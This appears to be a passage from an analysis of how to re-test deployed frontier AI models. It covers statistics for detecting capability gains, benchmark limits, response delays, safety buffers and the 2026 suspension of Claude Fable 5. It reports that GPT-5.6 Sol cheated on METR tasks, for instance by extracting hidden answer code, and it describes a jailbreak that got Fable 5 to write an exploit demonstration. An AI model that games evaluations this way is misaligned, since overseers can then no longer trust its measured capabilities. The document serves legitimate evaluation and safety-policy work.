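A low biology score may therefore reflect a model's filters more than its knowledge, so testers who want to measure capability ask for a version without refusals. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR got access to both the final model and a version it called "railfree".

Testers can imitate a criminal group by hiring good engineers and buying a similar amount of computing power, but they can't test a model with a state's secret data. Forecasts can only partly make up for this. Goemans and colleagues think forecasting is promising for inference compute, where scores rise fairly regularly, but harder for scaffolds. For restricted assets such as secret data, they say even the current effect is difficult to estimate.

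A model may also perform differently when it recognises a test.

### Telling a gain from luck

Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 tasks and it solves 30. A year later, the developer tests the same model with a new scaffold on 100 other tasks of the same kind, and it solves 40. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

√(0.3 × 0.7/100 + 0.4 × 0.6/100) ≈ 0.067,

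or about 6.7 percentage points. The improvement of 10 points is only about 1.5 standard errors, and the usual 5% significance level requires 1.96. The developer can't distinguish the gain from noise.

A large improvement is still possible, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 23. If the true rates are 30% and 40%, a comparison of this size will detect the difference only about a third of the time, so a developer that reports "no significant change" has learned very little about whether the model improved.

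The number of tasks needed in each run is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²,

where d is the difference to detect and V is the variance of the difference for a single task. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For two separate sets of tasks, V is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.45, which gives about 353 tasks in each run.

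The developer needs far fewer tasks if it gives both versions the same ones, because only the tasks on which their results differ then matter. If, out of all the tasks, the new scaffold solves 15% that the old one failed and fails 5% that the old one solved, V is 0.15 + 0.05 − (0.15 − 0.05)² = 0.19, and the developer needs about 149 tasks.

| Design | True change | Tasks needed in each run |
|---|---|---|
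| Different tasks | 30% to 40% | About 353 |
| Different tasks | 30% to 35% | About 1,370 |
| Same tasks, with 15% newly solved and 5% newly failed | 30% to 40% | About 149 |
| Same tasks, with 25% newly solved and 15% newly failed | 30% to 40% | About 306 |

These figures assume one attempt per task, a two-sided test, and independent tasks drawn at random from a large pool. Tasks are independent if success on one doesn't change the chance of success on another. Ten hacking tasks that depend on the same trick would provide little more evidence than one. The last row is for less consistent results. Some tasks will switch between success and failure by luck, as they did when Liu and Han reran the same scaffold.

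Many published tests are much smaller than this. Fang and colleagues used 15 software flaws, and McFadyen and colleagues used 12 problems from FrontierMath. A small test can still detect a huge gain, like GPT-4's 13 successes out of 15, but it will often miss a moderate one.

Repeated attempts at the same task add less information than attempts at new tasks. METR makes six attempts at each task. On tasks near the limit of GPT-5's ability (90 minutes to three hours of human work), the model succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If it solved the remaining tasks half the time, six attempts at each task would give about as precise a result as one attempt at each of 1.4 times as many tasks. Repeated attempts help more when both versions of a model try the same tasks, because differences in difficulty then largely cancel out.

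Luck is a particular problem when successes are rare, and rare successes may matter most for safety. If a model fails all ten attempts at a simulated attack, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). Even if the rate is only 5%, an attacker who can try 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

### When a test runs out of hard tasks

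If a model already solves 95 of 100 tasks, a better scaffold can add at most five points to its score, however much it improves the model's performance on other tasks. METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, has run into this limit. It is the task length at which a model would succeed half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, so the test needs enough tasks that the model often fails.

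In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. In May, it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol caused a further problem, because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In its report on the model, METR (2026) gave three estimates of the time horizon:

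| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but it based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

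None of the three methods is clearly right. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the task, so counting the attempt as a success overstates its skill at programming. Counting it as a failure ignores the skill it took to find the answer, which may be the skill that matters in a test of hacking. METR thinks the prompts in a scaffold can influence how often a model cheats, so a new scaffold could make a model more capable and still lower its score, if the model also cheated more and METR counted those attempts as failures.

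Other tests have similar trouble with rule-breaking. In SemiAnalysis's benchmark, models broke at least one task rule in 196 of 200 cybersecurity attempts, according to Tamindir.

A test can also be too hard to show progress. Every model scored zero on the legal tasks in SemiAnalysis's benchmark, so a model could get much better at legal work without its score changing.

METR has since added harder tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update based on METR's tests of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, and some require judgement. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations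 for METR's researchers to score.

The researchers did not consider any of these designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. If METR had recorded only whether a design was useful, its results would presumably have shown no progress. Graded scores can show a gain before a model starts to pass, although they depend more on who does the grading.

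### From a test score to real danger

Capability thresholds usually describe what people could do with a model, but most tests measure what the model does on its own. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, concerns how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. A model could answer every written question about a pathogen correctly and still not help a novice who contaminates the samples. Another model might score lower but be very good at explaining what went wrong.

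An uplift trial measures more directly how much a model helps people complete a task. Researchers randomly assign some people to work with the model and others to work without it, then compare how many in each group succeed. When Anthropic evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet for biological risk, it used both trials with novices and tests of the model alone.

Such trials need many people. If 10% of novices succeed without the model and 20% with it, a trial needs about 196 people in each group, by the formula above, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running a laboratory trial of that size every time somebody publishes a new scaffold would be impractical. Developers therefore test the model alone in most re-tests, and have to judge how much more a higher-scoring model would help a real person.

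Better evidence about this gap comes from AI research, because AI companies can observe their own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. METR's lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, 11.3 hours, would suggest a success rate above 50% on both groups of tasks.

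Part of the difference comes from how each organisation estimates human time. The people METR hires don't know the project in advance, so they probably take longer than an employee who does. A task METR rates at eight hours might take an OpenAI researcher much less. These estimates are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would change every time horizon by a factor of 2.3. A model with a measured horizon of 12 hours could then have a true horizon of about 5 or 28 hours. This error matters if a developer compares a model with a fixed threshold, but much less if it compares the same model before and after an improvement, because the error affects both measurements.

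Benchmark tasks also differ from real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several differences that METR acknowledged: a program can score the tasks automatically, the model doesn't have to deal with other agents, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that such benchmarks greatly overestimate what models can do in real research.

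These are good objections to treating a time horizon as a prediction about real work, but weaker objections to using the same tasks for a re-test, because an unrealistic task can still show that a new scaffold helps. But the re-test will miss improvements in abilities the tasks don't exercise. A scaffold that makes a model better at coordinating with other agents, for example, would not raise its score on tasks that involve no other agents.

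A low success rate on real work is also less reassuring about misuse than about employment. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. An employer may need the whole job done, but an attacker can give the model the parts it does well and have people do the rest. The espionage group of 2025 divided its work similarly.

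### Making a re-test more informative

Fixed reference tasks make it easier to detect a change in a model. They allow the comparison that needed 149 tasks instead of 353, and they prevent a change in the test from being mistaken for a change in the model. When METR enlarged its task collection in January, its estimates for older models moved, mainly because of the new tasks and random noise. An evaluator who adds tasks should also run the old set-up on the new tasks, with the same machines and token limits.

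Reference tasks have to stay private, or models may learn the answers in training. When METR tests an open-weight model hosted by a company, it sends its private tasks only if that company supports zero data retention. Zero-retention contracts help evaluators keep their tests secret, but they also make it harder for developers to monitor customers.

Reference tasks eventually become too easy, so evaluators also need new hard ones, which are expensive. Timing three people on each of 30 tasks that take 40 hours would require 3,600 hours of skilled work, even if everyone succeeded. Tasks without a clear right answer also need people to grade them. The graders could score work from the old and new set-ups together, without knowing which is which, so that their expectations don't affect the result.

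Outside testers bring different techniques and have less reason to hope for a low score. But the developer often limits what they can do and say. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 for a preliminary evaluation before its release. It used five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text. METR also said it was not trying to verify whether the model complied with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

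OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An outside re-test would be more useful if the developer agreed beforehand to let the testers publish their conclusions about risk, apart from genuine trade secrets. The testers also need enough time. METR usually needs about two weeks to run its standard tests on a new model, so a two-week re-test leaves little time to develop a better scaffold.

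Finally, evaluators can state their elicitation budget: how many people worked on the scaffold and for how long, which scaffolds they tried, how many attempts the model got at each task, how many tokens it could use, and whether anyone fine-tuned it. Readers can then judge which attackers the result applies to. A report that a model could not break into a network is much stronger evidence if two engineers spent three weeks on the scaffold than if they spent an afternoon.

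## Can a gain be found and acted on in time?

Even an excellent re-test finds a gain only after people have been able to use it. The detection and response delay is the time from when a gain becomes available to when safeguards against it are working. It consists of the time spent waiting for the next test, running it, deciding what to do, and putting new safeguards in place.

Testing more often shortens only the time it takes to find a new ability. If a company tested every month but took six months to agree on a response, a dangerous ability could still be available for more than six months.

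### How much can change during the delay

If a model's ability doubles every T months and the delay lasts D months, its ability grows by a factor of 2^(D/T) before the new safeguards work.

Suppose ability doubles every four months, and testing, deciding and installing safeguards take two months in total. If the developer tests every six months, a technique published the day after a test won't be tested for almost six months. The delay between publication and safeguards can last up to eight months, in which ability grows by a factor of 2^(8/4), or fourfold. With quarterly tests, the longest delay is five months, and ability grows by a factor of 2^(5/4), or about 2.4-fold.

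| Time between tests | Longest delay | Growth if ability doubles every 4 months | Growth if ability doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8 months | 4-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 3 months | 5 months | 2.4-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 1 month | 3 months | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Continuous testing | 2 months | 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold |

Even if a developer tested continuously, testing and response would still take two months. A developer that already tests every month can therefore gain more by responding faster than by testing more often.

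Danger does not always grow at the same rate as ability. If ability is measured by METR's time horizon, a fourfold increase means a model that could manage two-hour tasks can now manage eight-hour ones. This would make little difference to some kinds of misuse, but it might make some attacks possible for the first time.

Four months is close to several recent estimates of how fast the time horizon doubles, and seven months is close to METR's older, long-run estimate. But these estimates describe successive new models, each with new training. A single released model improves only through better prompts, tools and other enhancements, and nobody knows how fast. The figures in the table illustrate how the delay matters, and they may well overstate how fast a released model usually improves.

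Eli and Joel, working with SaferAI, tried to estimate this missing rate by extending the survey by Davidson and colleagues to look for a trend in compute-equivalent gains over time. They call their results very rough and say that forecasting these gains properly would take new experiments, especially on how well different enhancements combine, because two techniques that each help alone may overlap. They also recommend measuring the effect on dangerous abilities directly instead of using an average across many kinds of task.

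Capability may also rise in jumps rather than double at a steady rate. GPT-4 had been on sale for 13 months when Fang and colleagues described the short program that made it good at hacking. A developer that re-tested it before then without a similar program might have seen almost no change.

If gains come in jumps, a shorter delay reduces how long people can use a new ability before safeguards are in place, but it does not make any jump smaller. Suppose important techniques appear at random, once a year on average. The chance that at least one appears in any given eight months is 1 − e^(−8/12), or about 49%, compared with about 34% for five months. With six-monthly tests and two months for the response, each new technique would go without a suitable safeguard for five months on average, or three and a half with quarterly tests.

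### How large a safety buffer needs to be

The length of the delay determines how large a safety buffer a developer needs.

Suppose a developer tests a model in January and chooses safeguards based on the result. The next test is in July, and any new safeguards take effect in September, so the January safeguards have to be adequate for eight months. If the model's ability doubles every four months, it must be at no more than a quarter of the threshold in January to stay below it until September. If the threshold is eight-hour tasks, the developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once the model could manage two-hour tasks.

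More generally, if I is the interval between tests and R is the time needed for testing and response, the buffer has to be a factor of at least

B = 2^((I + R)/T).

A buffer of this size covers only the expected growth. If actual growth is as likely to be above the estimate as below it, the buffer will be too small half the time, so a cautious developer needs a larger one. The buffer needs to be larger still if the developer's tests understate what the model can do.

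After a theft, the developer cannot respond to new gains by recalling or restricting the stolen copy. The buffer then has to cover all later gains for as long as the copy remains useful. If the copy is useful for two years and ability doubles every four months, the buffer must be a factor of 2^(24/4), or 64. With a doubling time of seven months, it is about 11. With secure weights and six-monthly tests, the same assumptions require a buffer of four. A real model would probably reach the limits of its underlying ability before improving 64-fold, but the comparison shows how much a developer relies on being able to respond.

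Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, measured its buffer in effective compute. The company planned to test after every fourfold increase and aimed for a sixfold buffer, so a model's effective compute could grow fourfold between tests and still have a factor of 1.5 left while the next evaluation took place.

In its 2024 review of how well it had followed the policy, Anthropic said it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer. It could not make confident predictions with its methods, so it had relied on observations and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

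A sixfold buffer would also have been small compared with many of the compute-equivalent gains Davidson and colleagues found. The two measures are similar, though not identical, so a single technique the testers had missed could have used up the whole buffer. Techniques they had already tried would not have used up any of it.

The second version of Anthropic's policy kept some margin but gave no figure for it. The margin was meant to allow for someone stealing the model, or altering it through Anthropic's own fine-tuning service, "in the months following testing". A thief can keep improving a copy for much longer than that. If a model was only just below a threshold, Anthropic could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready.

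A developer could use a smaller buffer if it could forecast gains accurately. Under the second version of the policy, Anthropic's forecasts were only informal. Goemans and colleagues write that it is currently difficult to base important safety decisions on forecasts. They want researchers to measure the gap between a base model and its enhanced versions, and to predict how that gap will change.

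Extra tokens had a regular effect on results in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, which could already be useful for forecasting. A developer that knows how fast token prices are falling could use this pattern to estimate what an attacker with a fixed budget will be able to do next year.

### Who suspended Claude Fable 5, and why

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how quickly a company can withdraw a hosted model. But according to Anthropic, the suspension did not involve a newly discovered capability.

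Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer. The order barred access only for foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, but Anthropic applied the restriction to everyone to make sure it complied.

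The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to the jailbreak Amazon researchers had found. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. If this is right, the Amazon researchers had found a gap in the safeguards, but the ability it exposed was already available elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion and reported no independent repeat of the comparison. CAISI researchers did test the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were very strong.

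While the models were offline, Anthropic worked with the government and trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the government had relaxed the controls. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after customers had been without it for 19 days. Mythos 5 returned more gradually, starting with a set of US organisations that the government approved on 26 June.

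Those 19 days include negotiations as well as technical work, so they don't measure how long a classifier takes to train. A company might need longer to respond to a real gain in capability. Anthropic had a precise description of the technique it needed to block, but a re-test might show only that a new scaffold makes the model better at hacking in general.

### What each response costs

The mildest response is to change the standing instructions a model receives with each request. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic kept this as a stopgap for jailbreaks it could not immediately fix. This requires no retraining, but a user who has already got past the model's refusal training may get past the new instructions too.

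A developer can also make its classifiers more sensitive, but they then block more harmless requests. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it will block about 1,000 harmless requests for every dangerous one it catches. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 interrupted routine programming and debugging more often, although the blocked requests went to Opus 4.8 instead of going unanswered.

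Restrictions can also damage customers' trust, especially if the developer hides them. Fable 5 launched with a hidden safeguard that affected people developing advanced language models. Goldman reports that, after complaints, Anthropic decided to make it visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". The company warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

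Limits on features or users can be better targeted. If a model becomes dangerous only when it works for many hours, the developer can limit task length for everyone except verified customers. This would not affect ordinary conversations, but a business whose agents run overnight might have to redesign its product. Under Anthropic's first policy, if the company discovered that it had underestimated a released model, it would stop offering the model to new customers, then check existing uses for serious risks.

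A rollback, which returns customers to an earlier version, works well if the developer's own update caused the gain. If the gain came from a scaffold published by someone else, the earlier version may work almost as well with it, in which case the developer would have to replace the model with a much weaker one.

Withdrawing a hosted model is the fastest complete response, and the most disruptive. A developer can reduce the disruption by keeping a suitable substitute available. Anthropic's other models stayed online in June 2026, so customers whose work did not require the strongest model could switch to another.

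The cases with known dates give some idea of how long different responses take.

| Case | How it came to light | Time taken to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code, 2025 | Anthropic's monitoring detected suspicious activity | Ten days to map the operation, with account bans along the way |
| Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview, 2026 | Anthropic learned of it after about two weeks of use | 90 minutes to contain it |
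| Bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, 2026 | Amazon researchers found it | Withdrawal on the day of the government's order; return after 19 days |
| Fable 5's overly broad biology classifier, 2026 | Anthropic knew about the problem at launch | 59 days until a more precise version |

None of these cases began with a scheduled re-test, so they are evidence of how fast a company can respond to a known problem, but not of how fast it would discover a gain in capability.

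Two months seems a reasonable assumption for testing and response. The second version of Anthropic's policy allowed about a month for testing and deciding, and the company spent several weeks rewriting and retraining the biology classifier. A developer could shorten the dangerous part of that period by restricting the model as soon as a screening test gives a worrying result, then relaxing the restriction if the full evaluation does not confirm the result.

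Decisions also take time, especially when a company and a government disagree about how serious a problem is. After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate jailbreaks by how far they take a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort they take to use, and how easy they are to find. For the most severe cases, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity.

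Developers could assess new scaffolds in much the same way. Agreeing beforehand on what counts as severe would leave less to argue about when a dangerous scaffold appears. The scale alone would not have settled the June case, because someone would still have had to test whether weaker models could do the same things.

### Ways to shorten or avoid the delay

| Remedy | Main advantage | Main weakness |
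|---|---|---|
| Test when a new technique appears | Removes most of the wait for a scheduled test | Misses techniques that people keep private |
| Run automated tests continuously | Can detect a change within days | Finds only what its tasks and scaffolds can reveal |
| Use a larger safety buffer | Brings in stronger safeguards earlier | Restricts models that may not be dangerous |
| Release in stages | Limits who can use a new ability at first | Delays access, and may end before a technique appears |
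| Add precautionary safeguards | Protection is already there when a gain arrives | Blocks harmless work, and covers only the dangers a developer expects |

If a developer needed a week to notice a new technique and two months to test and respond, ability in the first illustration would grow about 1.5-fold before the response was complete, compared with up to fourfold under six-monthly tests. Triggered tests are therefore attractive for published scaffolds, but they work best alongside scheduled tests, which can catch a technique whose importance nobody recognised at first.

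Current policies do not always include such a trigger. Besides its regular Risk Reports, Anthropic promises an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A new technique for an old model is not listed as a trigger. The regular reports describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so if the next report comes six months later, the information in the last one may be seven months old.

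Automated tests can catch changes the developer makes, including accidental ones. But if the model and its scaffold stay the same, the results of a nightly test vary only at random. The test can't find a gain unless people keep adding new scaffolds, tools and prompts, which is the most difficult part of continuous testing.

A model's refusals can also make scores hard to compare over time. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but only 55.56% if refusals counted as failures. An outsider who repeated the test after a change to the classifiers might get a very different score from the same model.

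Staged release limits the number of people who can exploit a gain in the early months. Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners for defensive work. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. Withdrawing a model at this stage affects fewer customers, and the partners may discover new uses that the developer can then test. But a small group will try fewer techniques than the public, so an early period without discoveries may be falsely reassuring.

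Precautionary safeguards can be applied before a gain is found. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because its assessments showed that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Blocked questions went to a less capable model. The restriction interfered with ordinary requests, such as help interpreting laboratory results, but it let people in other fields use Fable 5 while the company improved the classifier. Waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

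The August revision reduced these interruptions by about 85%. Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so it was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic plans to give trusted researchers more access, which would leave the precaution in place for everyone else.

Anthropic handled hacking in a similar way. It made Fable 5's classifiers block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a slightly successful jailbreak would unlock only those. Anthropic says this happened with the Amazon researchers' technique. This safety margin can absorb small surprises without anyone having to respond quickly, but it protects only the hosted service.

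### The case against testing too often

Anthropic lengthened its own test interval to avoid rushed, poorer evaluations, and simple arithmetic supports the concern. Suppose that each test has a probability p of detecting a real gain, independently of earlier tests. The average time from the appearance of the gain to its detection is

I × (1/p − 1/2),

where I is again the interval between tests. A careful six-monthly test that detects 80% of gains takes an average of four and a half months. A hurried quarterly test that detects only a third of them takes seven and a half. The quarterly test is faster only if it detects more than half of the gains. Even that may be too generous to the quarterly test, because testers who leave out the same technique every time will keep missing the same gain.

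Testing more often also produces more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of showing a gain that isn't there, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 10% with two tests, 19% with four and 46% with twelve. A developer that tests for several dangers at once will have more false alarms. If it tightens the classifiers after every alarm, customers will often face tighter restrictions even though the model has not changed.

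Evaluations also take up skilled people's time. If a full evaluation takes a month, a team that does one every quarter spends a third of the year on them. That leaves less time to study new scaffolds or build harder tasks, both of which would make the next evaluation more informative.

Evaluators already face tight deadlines before a release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists how long outsiders had access to various models. The list comes from AI-assisted research with only spot checks, so individual entries may be wrong. It reports that the UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 and METR had three weeks with GPT-5. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research declined to formally assess Opus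 4.6 because it expected the experiments needed to take a long time.

Unlike these evaluations, a re-test has no launch deadline, because the model is already on sale. A developer would lose that advantage if it scheduled full evaluations so close together that each had to be rushed, so short screening tests are better suited to frequent checks.
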